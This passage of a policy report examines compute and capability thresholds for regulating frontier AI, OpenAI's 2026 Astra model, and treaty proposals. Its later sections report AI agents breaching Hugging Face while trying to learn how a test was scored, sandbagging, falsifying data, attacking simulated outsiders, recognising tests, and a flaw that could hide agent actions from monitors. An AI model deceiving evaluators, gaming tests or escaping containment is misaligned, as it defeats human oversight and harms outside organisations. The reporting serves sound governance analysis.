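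Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the problem worse. In recent years they have trailed the best closed models by a few months to about a year. An open developer that matches the 3 × 10^26 model a year later would need about 10^26 operations if the compute required falls threefold a year, but only 1.5 × 10^25 if it falls twentyfold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* puts fine-tuning at typically under 1% of pre-training compute, so no threshold near the frontier would cover someone who downloaded the model and fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards.

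### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. When they wrote, later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. To count later training, regulators would have had to measure every fine-tuned version, for very little extra accuracy.

That advice was soon out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report estimates that training after pre-training had grown to between 10% and 20% of a model's total training compute. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for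 pre-training and later training makes up 20% of the total, the model takes 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. It passes a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts both stages, as California's does.

A law can count the computing operations used in reinforcement learning, but it can't easily allow for how much more ability each operation may add. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They think SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

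DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, is a clearer case because the company published the details. R1 roughly matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek built it by further training an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3's pre-training, about a third of the European threshold.

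OpenAI's GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier, but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at about 6.4 × 10^25 operations but describes the estimate as low-precision. If that figure is roughly right, both models fall below California's threshold and GPT-4.5 is above Europe's.

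Caputo (2025) explains why the shift away from pre-training matters to regulators. When companies improved models mainly through larger pre-training runs, officials could roughly predict a model's abilities from its compute and prepare for them. They could also find the companies by looking for huge concentrations of chips. Reinforcement learning may make the companies harder to find, too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling (2025)* notes that the machines need to exchange fewer updates, which makes it easier to spread the work over many sites.

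### Abilities that depend on computing at the time of use

Models like o1 also perform better if they spend more time on a question. This uses inference compute, the computing a finished model does when somebody uses it, and the thresholds don't count it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance (2025)*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that enough inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach".

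Ord doubts that giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much inference compute would improve its performance much, because gains tend to level off until researchers find better ways to use the compute. But he also reproduces a result in which performance kept rising as compute grew 10,000-fold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the related case of a system that runs hundreds of small models in parallel. Each model might be far below the threshold, but together they could do work that none of them could do alone.

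By September 2026 lawmakers had not closed the gap. *Beyond Training (2026)* reviewed the laws that use training-compute thresholds and found none that imposes duties based on the compute used for inference. A law can regulate how a developer uses a model that is already above the threshold, but a smaller model isn't covered however heavily it is used.

Adding inference to the total would not help much, because the inference for one dangerous task would hardly change it. A model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 uses about 8 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens while solving a problem. Even if its user multiplied that by 10,000, the problem would take about 8 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of Europe's threshold.

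A threshold that counted the compute from everyone's use of a model could catch harmless systems. A small model with 8 billion parameters that wrote two trillion tokens a day would pass 10^25 operations within a year, even if people used it only to find recipes. Ord points out that whether a model crossed such a threshold would depend partly on how people used it. He suggests that lawmakers might add a second, lower threshold for training compute, presumably for systems that make good use of inference. That would catch more reasoning models, but also many ordinary ones.

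### More ordinary models above the threshold

Even if the threshold stays the same, the laws will cover more and more ordinary models because computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the price assumed earlier, and would cost about $35 million after two doublings.

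Hooker complained in 2024 that no model in use had reached the American threshold of 10^26, and worried that a threshold set too high would be merely decorative. That criticism has aged badly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates from April 2025 of two public models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25. They then forecast the total number of models released by the end of each year, with a 90% interval in brackets:

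| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached similar results. Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Even the number of existing models is very uncertain, because many developers don't publish their training compute. When Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, it could not rule out another 22.

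These totals overstate the work for regulators in some ways. They include old models that few people still use, and Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe or America. One company may also own ten of the models and follow the same safety framework for all of them. But both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, which misses some less prominent ones.

A growing list of covered models is a problem mainly because officials have limited attention. If they have enough experts to examine 15 models a year properly but receive notices about 50, they may spend much of their time on models that were impressive three years ago. Smaller companies would also have to pay for assessments lawmakers designed for OpenAI and Google.

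### Disagreements over what to count

The first section said that two engineers with the same records should reach roughly the same compute figure. They will do so only if the law is clear about which computations to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several cases that a law would have to settle:

- A run fails halfway and the company restarts it from a saved copy. The law could count the repeated work once or twice.
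- A company tries an experimental method on a model and it brings no improvement. The law could include or ignore that compute.
- A model keeps learning after release. If all of its later computing counts as training, any popular model will eventually pass the threshold.
- A model above the threshold designs a better method, and the company uses the method to train a new model below the threshold. The law could treat the new model as covered because of where the method came from.

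*Practical Principles* warns that developers could game the compute count if they are allowed to leave out repeated work and abandoned branches of a project. Hooker describes a similar loophole in the lower threshold that Biden's executive order set for biological models. A developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training data.

Some disputes would come from simple mistakes. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. An official who put the larger number into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.3 × 10^24 and wrongly place V3 far above the European threshold.

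Lawmakers can answer these questions in detailed guidance, as the European Commission has begun to do. But Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can keep the answers current while training methods change so quickly. They also expect American states to give different answers, so a model might count as frontier in one state but not in another.

### Moving the threshold

There are good reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold, which complicates the obvious fix of updating it regularly, as the American superintelligence bill would have an official do every year. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient methods are a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing and evidence that the covered models are fairly safe are reasons to raise it.

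Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, the legislature has to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to keep covering that level. If it wants to cover only models close to the frontier, it has to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Those runs have grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate the threshold would have to be 1.6 × 10^27 after two years, which is 144 times the lower figure.

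Whether the compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on which danger the legislature wants to prevent. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous no matter how much better the newest models are, so a law against that danger needs a falling threshold. If the legislature is worried that the next generation of models will have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train the most advanced models.

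Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that rises automatically, covering any new model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. They forecast that it would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a manageable number for a regulator, though the 90% intervals run from about 6 to 35.

Under the automatic version, a model leaves the scheme when somebody trains one more than ten times as large, even though the first model is just as dangerous as before. One company could exempt most of its competitors with a single enormous run. If it kept the size of that run secret, nobody else would know where the threshold was. Hooker's alternative is a threshold at a fixed percentile of the models released in a year, which depends less on the largest run. But that threshold would fall if developers released more small models and rise if they released fewer.

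*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* defines frontier AI without reference to compute, as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The definition would cover a distilled model or a model like R1, regardless of its compute. But it would not help an official who has to decide before training starts, and it would still exclude any model that fell more than a year behind.

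### Combining several measures

Hooker would also replace compute as the sole test with an index that combines several measures of performance. Such an index can hide a dangerous ability, because a model that is excellent at designing viruses and mediocre at everything else would have a modest average score. A law would do better to cover any model that scores high on at least one measure.

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. If the law covers only models that meet both thresholds, it exempts an old, weak model trained with a lot of compute, but it still misses R1. If meeting either threshold is enough, the law catches R1 but still covers the old model.

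Europe's rules come closest to the broad version, because the Commission can make exceptions for models on either side of the compute threshold. These exceptions correct much of what is wrong with a fixed threshold, if the Commission has enough staff to find the models below it. Developers of those models don't have to notify the Commission based on compute, so officials would have to learn about them from test results or the news.

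*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts whose advice Newsom sought after his veto, accepts that any threshold will be based more on what is measurable than on the dangers people fear. Compute thresholds have lasted partly because better measures become available too late. The number of users is unknown until release, and a developer can't test a model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained.

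### Thresholds for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop AI models instead of classifying the models. They wrote the paper, which gives their own views, before Ball joined the White House's science office. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

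Such a rule avoids most of the counting problems. It makes no difference whether the company spends its money on pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference for its own research, or how it divides one model from the next. The rule could require the company to report regularly on any major new ability in any of its systems. It would also cover dangers that have little to do with the size of a particular model, such as poor protection against spies or a model used internally to help build others. Companies' spending probably changes more slowly than training methods do, so legislators would need to adjust the threshold less often.

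Unlike the revenue test in California and New York, a spending test can catch a company that has no product yet. But a $1 billion threshold is very high. The start-up in the earlier example would pay nearly $280 million for its training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It could train one of the most powerful models in the world without being covered by the law, unless it spent another $720 million on research that year. A $200 million threshold would cover the start-up, but also more companies that pose little danger.

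A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt to hide one would be easy to notice. This argument is persuasive for well-known American companies, but less so for a foreign developer whose accounts American officials can't inspect.

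Their definition of the research is vaguer than the spending test. It covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model whose adaptability or reasoning matches or exceeds typical human cognition. This brings back the problem of defining AGI, although a company with a billion-dollar budget for large language models would struggle to deny that its work fit the definition.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, many small groups could have those abilities, and a rule for big spenders would miss them. They admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure, and warn that strict rules on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement.

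A law can combine the two approaches by using one large model to identify a company and then regulating the whole company. California partly does this by testing for both compute and revenue. This keeps a company covered even if its newest model is more efficient than its last one, but only for duties that apply to the whole company.

### Using a threshold as a limit

A compute threshold can determine who has to report and run tests, as it does in Europe and California. It can also be a ceiling that nobody may exceed, as in the pause that the American superintelligence bill would impose at 10^25. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes that only developers who accept government oversight could train above the threshold. The criticisms of compute weaken the case for a reporting trigger and the case for a ceiling to different degrees.

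| Weakness | If the threshold triggers reports and tests | If the threshold is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Methods become more efficient | Officials miss later copies, but have probably seen the first such model | Developers reach the dangerous ability legally, below the ceiling |
| Inference adds ability | Officials miss some strong systems | Developers have a strong reason to spend more on inference |
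| Ordinary models exceed the threshold | Companies do unnecessary paperwork | Companies can't build useful and fairly safe models |
| The count is unclear | A company may file a report it didn't owe | Someone may face prosecution over an accounting dispute |
| Nobody can justify the exact number | Officials can correct mistakes after testing | A mistake forbids harmless work or permits dangerous work |

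Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the milder and less final its consequences should be. By that standard, Hooker's criticisms justify regular updates and a power to designate smaller models, but not abandoning compute as a reporting trigger. They are a much stronger argument against a permanent ceiling on compute.

A ceiling also removes the early warning that makes a trigger useful. Without a ceiling, the largest models usually reach a new ability first, and officials can examine them before smaller ones catch up. If nobody may train a large model, the first model with a dangerous new ability will be below the ceiling and look ordinary.

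A ceiling on training compute would still slow developers down, even as their methods improve. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year. The effective compute of the best models then grows 12-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase takes about 1.9 years. If a ceiling stops the runs from growing, only efficiency improves, and the same increase takes 4.2 years, a delay of 2.3 years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the delay is only 1.1 years.

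The delay might be longer in practice. MIRI's highest rates are for developers catching up with a leader, and under a worldwide ceiling there would be no larger model to copy. Researchers also could not test new methods in very large runs. But companies would shift the money and staff they now devote to larger runs into efficiency, which could shorten the delay.

To prevent AI systems from ever gaining a particular ability, the legislature would have to keep lowering the compute ceiling as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a ceiling of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^23 after four years. A training run of that size costs roughly $170,000 at today's prices, which a university group could pay from a research grant. A ceiling that stayed effective would therefore at first restrict a few large companies and gradually become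 a ban on ordinary academic research.

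## Whether capability thresholds stop dangerous development

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so it still applies when developers need less computing to reach the same capability. None of the frontier laws described earlier uses such a threshold to limit training. Companies use them in their own safety frameworks, and in 2026 an OpenAI model reached the highest level in the company's framework for the first time. OpenAI delayed some training, restricted the model's most dangerous features and began releasing it 27 days after the first warning.

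### From a harm to a safeguard

A company sets a capability threshold by naming a harm and identifying which ability would let a model cause it. The company decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability must have, and tests its models for the ability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

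Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability needs safeguards mainly before release, although some security measures start earlier. A model with Critical capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Under this report's grid, that rule would count as a moratorium if a government had made it. But OpenAI can end the halt itself. The framework requires a written standard and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and OpenAI writes the standard and decides what is sufficient.

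In one biology test, scientists wrote 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and 12 other experts with doctorates answered them. OpenAI set its "indicative threshold" at the experts' 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards. A score above the threshold counts as evidence, which a group of senior staff weighs with all the other results. The group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

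Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. In a case like that, the judgment can depend on a few words in the definition. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, records a later version of the policy that made the definition of CB-2 more specific.

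Anthropic had made a larger change in February 2026. Under earlier versions of its policy, it committed to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning resembles the argument that a country shouldn't pause while its rivals continue. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, so the company didn't need anyone's permission to change it.

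OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception, which allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

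The evidence was strong but left room for judgement. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without hints. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. It also defeated an operating system's protections within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

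OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of "many" critical systems, although it meant more work before release. A company in a hurry could have argued that one browser and one operating system do not meet that standard.

OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating, it restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions. This is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards by then. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, still described the update as future work.

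OpenAI substantially restricted the released model, reserving advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planning to admit more approved defenders later. In the system card's test of writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks and the version for approved defenders completed 92%. People who try to get around the restrictions will do better than 2.4%. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed for that purpose, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so other filters have to catch the rest.

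OpenAI warned that the safeguards might block customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Tests that reach their ceiling

A test can help locate a threshold only while some models still fail it. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used for the High cyber level because recent models had reached their ceiling. Astra then scored 100% on a newer test, ExploitBench, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. That score may be inflated, because the test uses published flaws and in at least one case the model recalled a different flaw. A perfect score can confirm that a model has passed some level of ability, but it can't show by how much, or whether the next model is more dangerous.

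Another difficulty with harder tests is that nobody knows which score should count as dangerous. To test for the Critical biological level, OpenAI has begun to use unpublished laboratory results. One test asks the model to predict how mutations change the activity of a human protein, where a perfect prediction scores 1. After internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, OpenAI provisionally set the threshold at 0.60. Astra scored 0.40. On an older test, about viruses that scientists use to deliver genes, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, so it would have exceeded the threshold if the experts had preferred 0.50.

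OpenAI acknowledges that capability thresholds are difficult to set. The tests also rely on proxies, since nobody can responsibly check whether a model can design a weapon by asking it to design one. A low score is therefore only indirect evidence that the model is safe.

Even a well-designed test shows only the minimum a model can do, because users find better ways to get work out of it after release. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single measurement as a lower bound. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post about the company's first framework, from 2023, the blogger thezvi argued that no company can draw out every ability that internet users will, and that it should set its thresholds accordingly. In practice, safeguards would have to start below the level of ability that the company fears.

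### Models that recognise a test

Testers also need a model to behave as it would outside the test. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest effort setting, the model's written reasoning referred to being in a test in 50.6% of samples. At a lower setting the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for an older model, GPT-5.5.

Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests. In one task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But Apollo had only three days to test it, and thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested.

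The UK's AI Security Institute found misbehaviour but couldn't be sure it was real. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 12% is much less worrying. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. The Institute started further experiments to find out how much this reasoning influenced Astra.

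Those tests measure how a model tends to behave. Capability tests have a related weakness, which is that a model can deliberately score badly, or "sandbag". OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection. The findings come largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra has hidden any ability of its own accord. But a model that hid an ability could stay officially below a threshold it had already passed. OpenAI's framework calls for better ways to draw out the ability, or else a cautious upper estimate of it, which is hard to make for an ability that nobody has observed.

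Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. This method is therefore becoming less reliable as the models become more dangerous.

### Companies as their own judges

Even with better tests, OpenAI would still write the thresholds, choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's critique of the 2025 version, called the framework's standard for High safeguards "super vague". The standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable, so outsiders have almost nothing to check.

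A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the committee supposedly has an effective right to approve the company's actions and can halt a release. Such a veto can keep a dangerous product from customers, but it would not have prevented the harm OpenAI's models caused during a test in July 2026.

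### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

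ExploitGym is the kind of test that capability thresholds depend on. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a model with the best available tools and nearly all its refusals removed, to measure how dangerous it could become in a criminal's hands. The test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, and a developer has to run it before knowing which threshold the model has reached. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, which would mean that the company's own use of the models was less protected than its customers' use.

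The High threshold should have provided some protection, because at that level the framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model during "large-scale internal deployment". Whether a test with 1,200 agents counts as deployment is debatable. OpenAI concedes that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which models could use tools.

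Not For Private Gain traces the problem to two months before the breach, when models learned to exploit their training environment. If this account is right, there was a warning during ordinary training, but a threshold based on test scores would not detect it, because it concerned what the models were inclined to do rather than how capable they were.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations in similar accidents during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

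### Whether existing law could have prevented the breach

OpenAI already had legal duties before release. The EU AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk arguably applied during testing, and properly isolating a dangerous test would be an obvious way to comply. But the Act may not fully cover models that a company hasn't put on the market, and the Commission's enforcement powers began about three weeks after the breach.

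California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from internal use but sets no standard for test environments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers its released models, and internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight. The agents in July did something close to circumventing oversight, though the damage was far below California's definition of a catastrophe.

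OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. California can enforce only the promises a company makes in the framework it publishes under the law, so it may be unable to enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level.

These duties, and South Korea's similar ones, probably would not have prevented the breach. A duty to report incidents applies only after an incident has happened. Prevention would have required a law mandating secure isolation and live monitoring of dangerous tests, and someone outside the company to inspect both before the test began.

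### What OpenAI held back, and why

OpenAI paused or restricted several kinds of work in the months after the breach. The table shows which of these changes resulted from the threshold and which resulted from accidents or other tests.

| What prompted it | What OpenAI held back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| The July breach | Runs in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI allowed runs to resume as they met new controls |
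| The July breach | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| The breach and Astra's possible Critical rating | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra's possible Critical rating | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | OpenAI moved the work to more secure systems in stages |
| Astra's confirmed Critical rating | Public access to advanced cyber features | Small test group first, wider access for defenders later |
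| A research model's limited internet access in September | Training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | Shelved, according to the Wall Street Journal |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources into safety. Monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. The company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Anthropic also stopped some work, including external cyber tests, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

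The capability threshold was useful in Astra's case. OpenAI had defined the Critical level 16 months before it needed the definition, when no particular product was at stake. In August its staff could compare Astra with a written standard instead of arguing from scratch about whether the model was too dangerous to treat normally. A compute threshold would almost certainly have covered Astra too, but it would not have shown that cyber tools in particular needed to be restricted.

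Still, the longest list of changes followed an accident. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly shelved because it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, not because it had reached a new level of capability. Capability thresholds don't directly measure that kind of reliability. It may matter more as models grow stronger, because a highly capable model that stays within its limits could be safer than a weaker one that ignores them.

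More weaknesses became known in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before restarting training, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and another in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use.

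On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published results from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One of the flaws they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

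### What thresholds leave a company free to create

OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical by testing it, by which time the capability existed. The company then had to protect the model from thieves, criminals and its own mistakes for as long as it kept a copy. Its framework did not require it to stop short of the capability or to delete the model. The framework also allows OpenAI to pursue the same capability in its next model if its safeguards are strong enough.

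The most relevant threshold for AGI is the one for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At that level, the framework requires security controls but does not restrict use. In one test of this ability, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments (78%), below the indicative threshold for High.

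A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up research so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024 (four weeks, for example) for several months. Under the second test, a company that waited for four months of such progress would have gone through about four generations before the model counted as Critical. The first test could apply much sooner, but someone has to decide what counts as superhuman, which is as difficult here as in the bills before Congress.

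A government that wanted to prevent this capability would need to act on forecasts. OpenAI's framework calls for extreme caution with models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it doesn't specify how certain the forecast must be or forbid training a model because of one.

### Safety cases before training

One proposal would require developers to argue that a project is safe before they begin. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) recommends that they use a safety case to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training as development. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The paper notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

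Suppose a company plans to test 1,200 agents on cyberattacks. The main claim in its safety case would be that no agent will harm an outside system. To support this claim, the company would have to show that the agents can't reach the internet, that monitors would detect an escape, and that staff would stop it in time.

Say its evidence suggests that each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting out and that the monitors miss 1 escape in 10. These numbers are invented. The chance that a given agent escapes unnoticed is 1 in 1,000, which sounds reassuring. But if the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is:

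1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

The agents in July exchanged messages, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Anyone who had to write out this argument before the test would have had good reason to ask for better isolation.

A safety case for training is harder to write because the developer has to make claims about a model that doesn't exist yet. It could forecast the model's abilities from smaller versions, promise to test it at set points during the run, and specify which results would make it stop training. The forecast might be wrong, and the tests would have the weaknesses described above. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, supports the approach but lists open questions about how to carry it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

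Who reviews a safety case also matters. OpenAI's framework already requires an internal report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the remaining risk. This resembles a safety case, but the company's own leaders approve it. Requiring a regulator to approve such a report before training would be a form of licensing.

### Evaluators inside the company

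Outside evaluators who work inside a company could partly make up for the lack of a regulator. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could watch training and internal tests as they happen, whereas Apollo had three days with a nearly finished Astra.

METR and Redwood's review suggests that such access is useful, since they found weaknesses in systems that outsiders normally don't see. But they could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed those weaknesses. An evaluator who depends on the company for access also has a reason to avoid offending it, and has no power to stop a training run. A contract could give evaluators the right to publish their findings without the company's approval, or to tell a government when they think a run should stop. The government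 would still need a law that lets it act on the warning.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. Under such rules, an official could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. But unless the rules also required approval before training, the official would usually learn of a dangerous capability only after a company had created it.

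## What an enforceable international ban would require

To prevent a dangerous capability, rather than discover it in a finished model, governments would have to stop the training and research that lead to it in every country with enough chips. No treaty does this, though Alex Sobel's bill would require the British Home Secretary to seek one. The most detailed draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have inspectors monitor AI chips around the world and governments outlaw much AI research. Governments could probably enforce its limit on large training runs. The research ban would be much harder to enforce, but without it the limit on training would stop working within a few years.

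### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. They would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Britain or Japan could join the coalition but would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members.

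The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a definition as hard to test as those in the national bills. But inspectors would rarely have to apply it, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limits on training are numerical. The costs below assume $2 per chip-hour, as in earlier examples.

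| Training run | Rule | Computing cost at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site | $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 | Prohibited | $140,000 |

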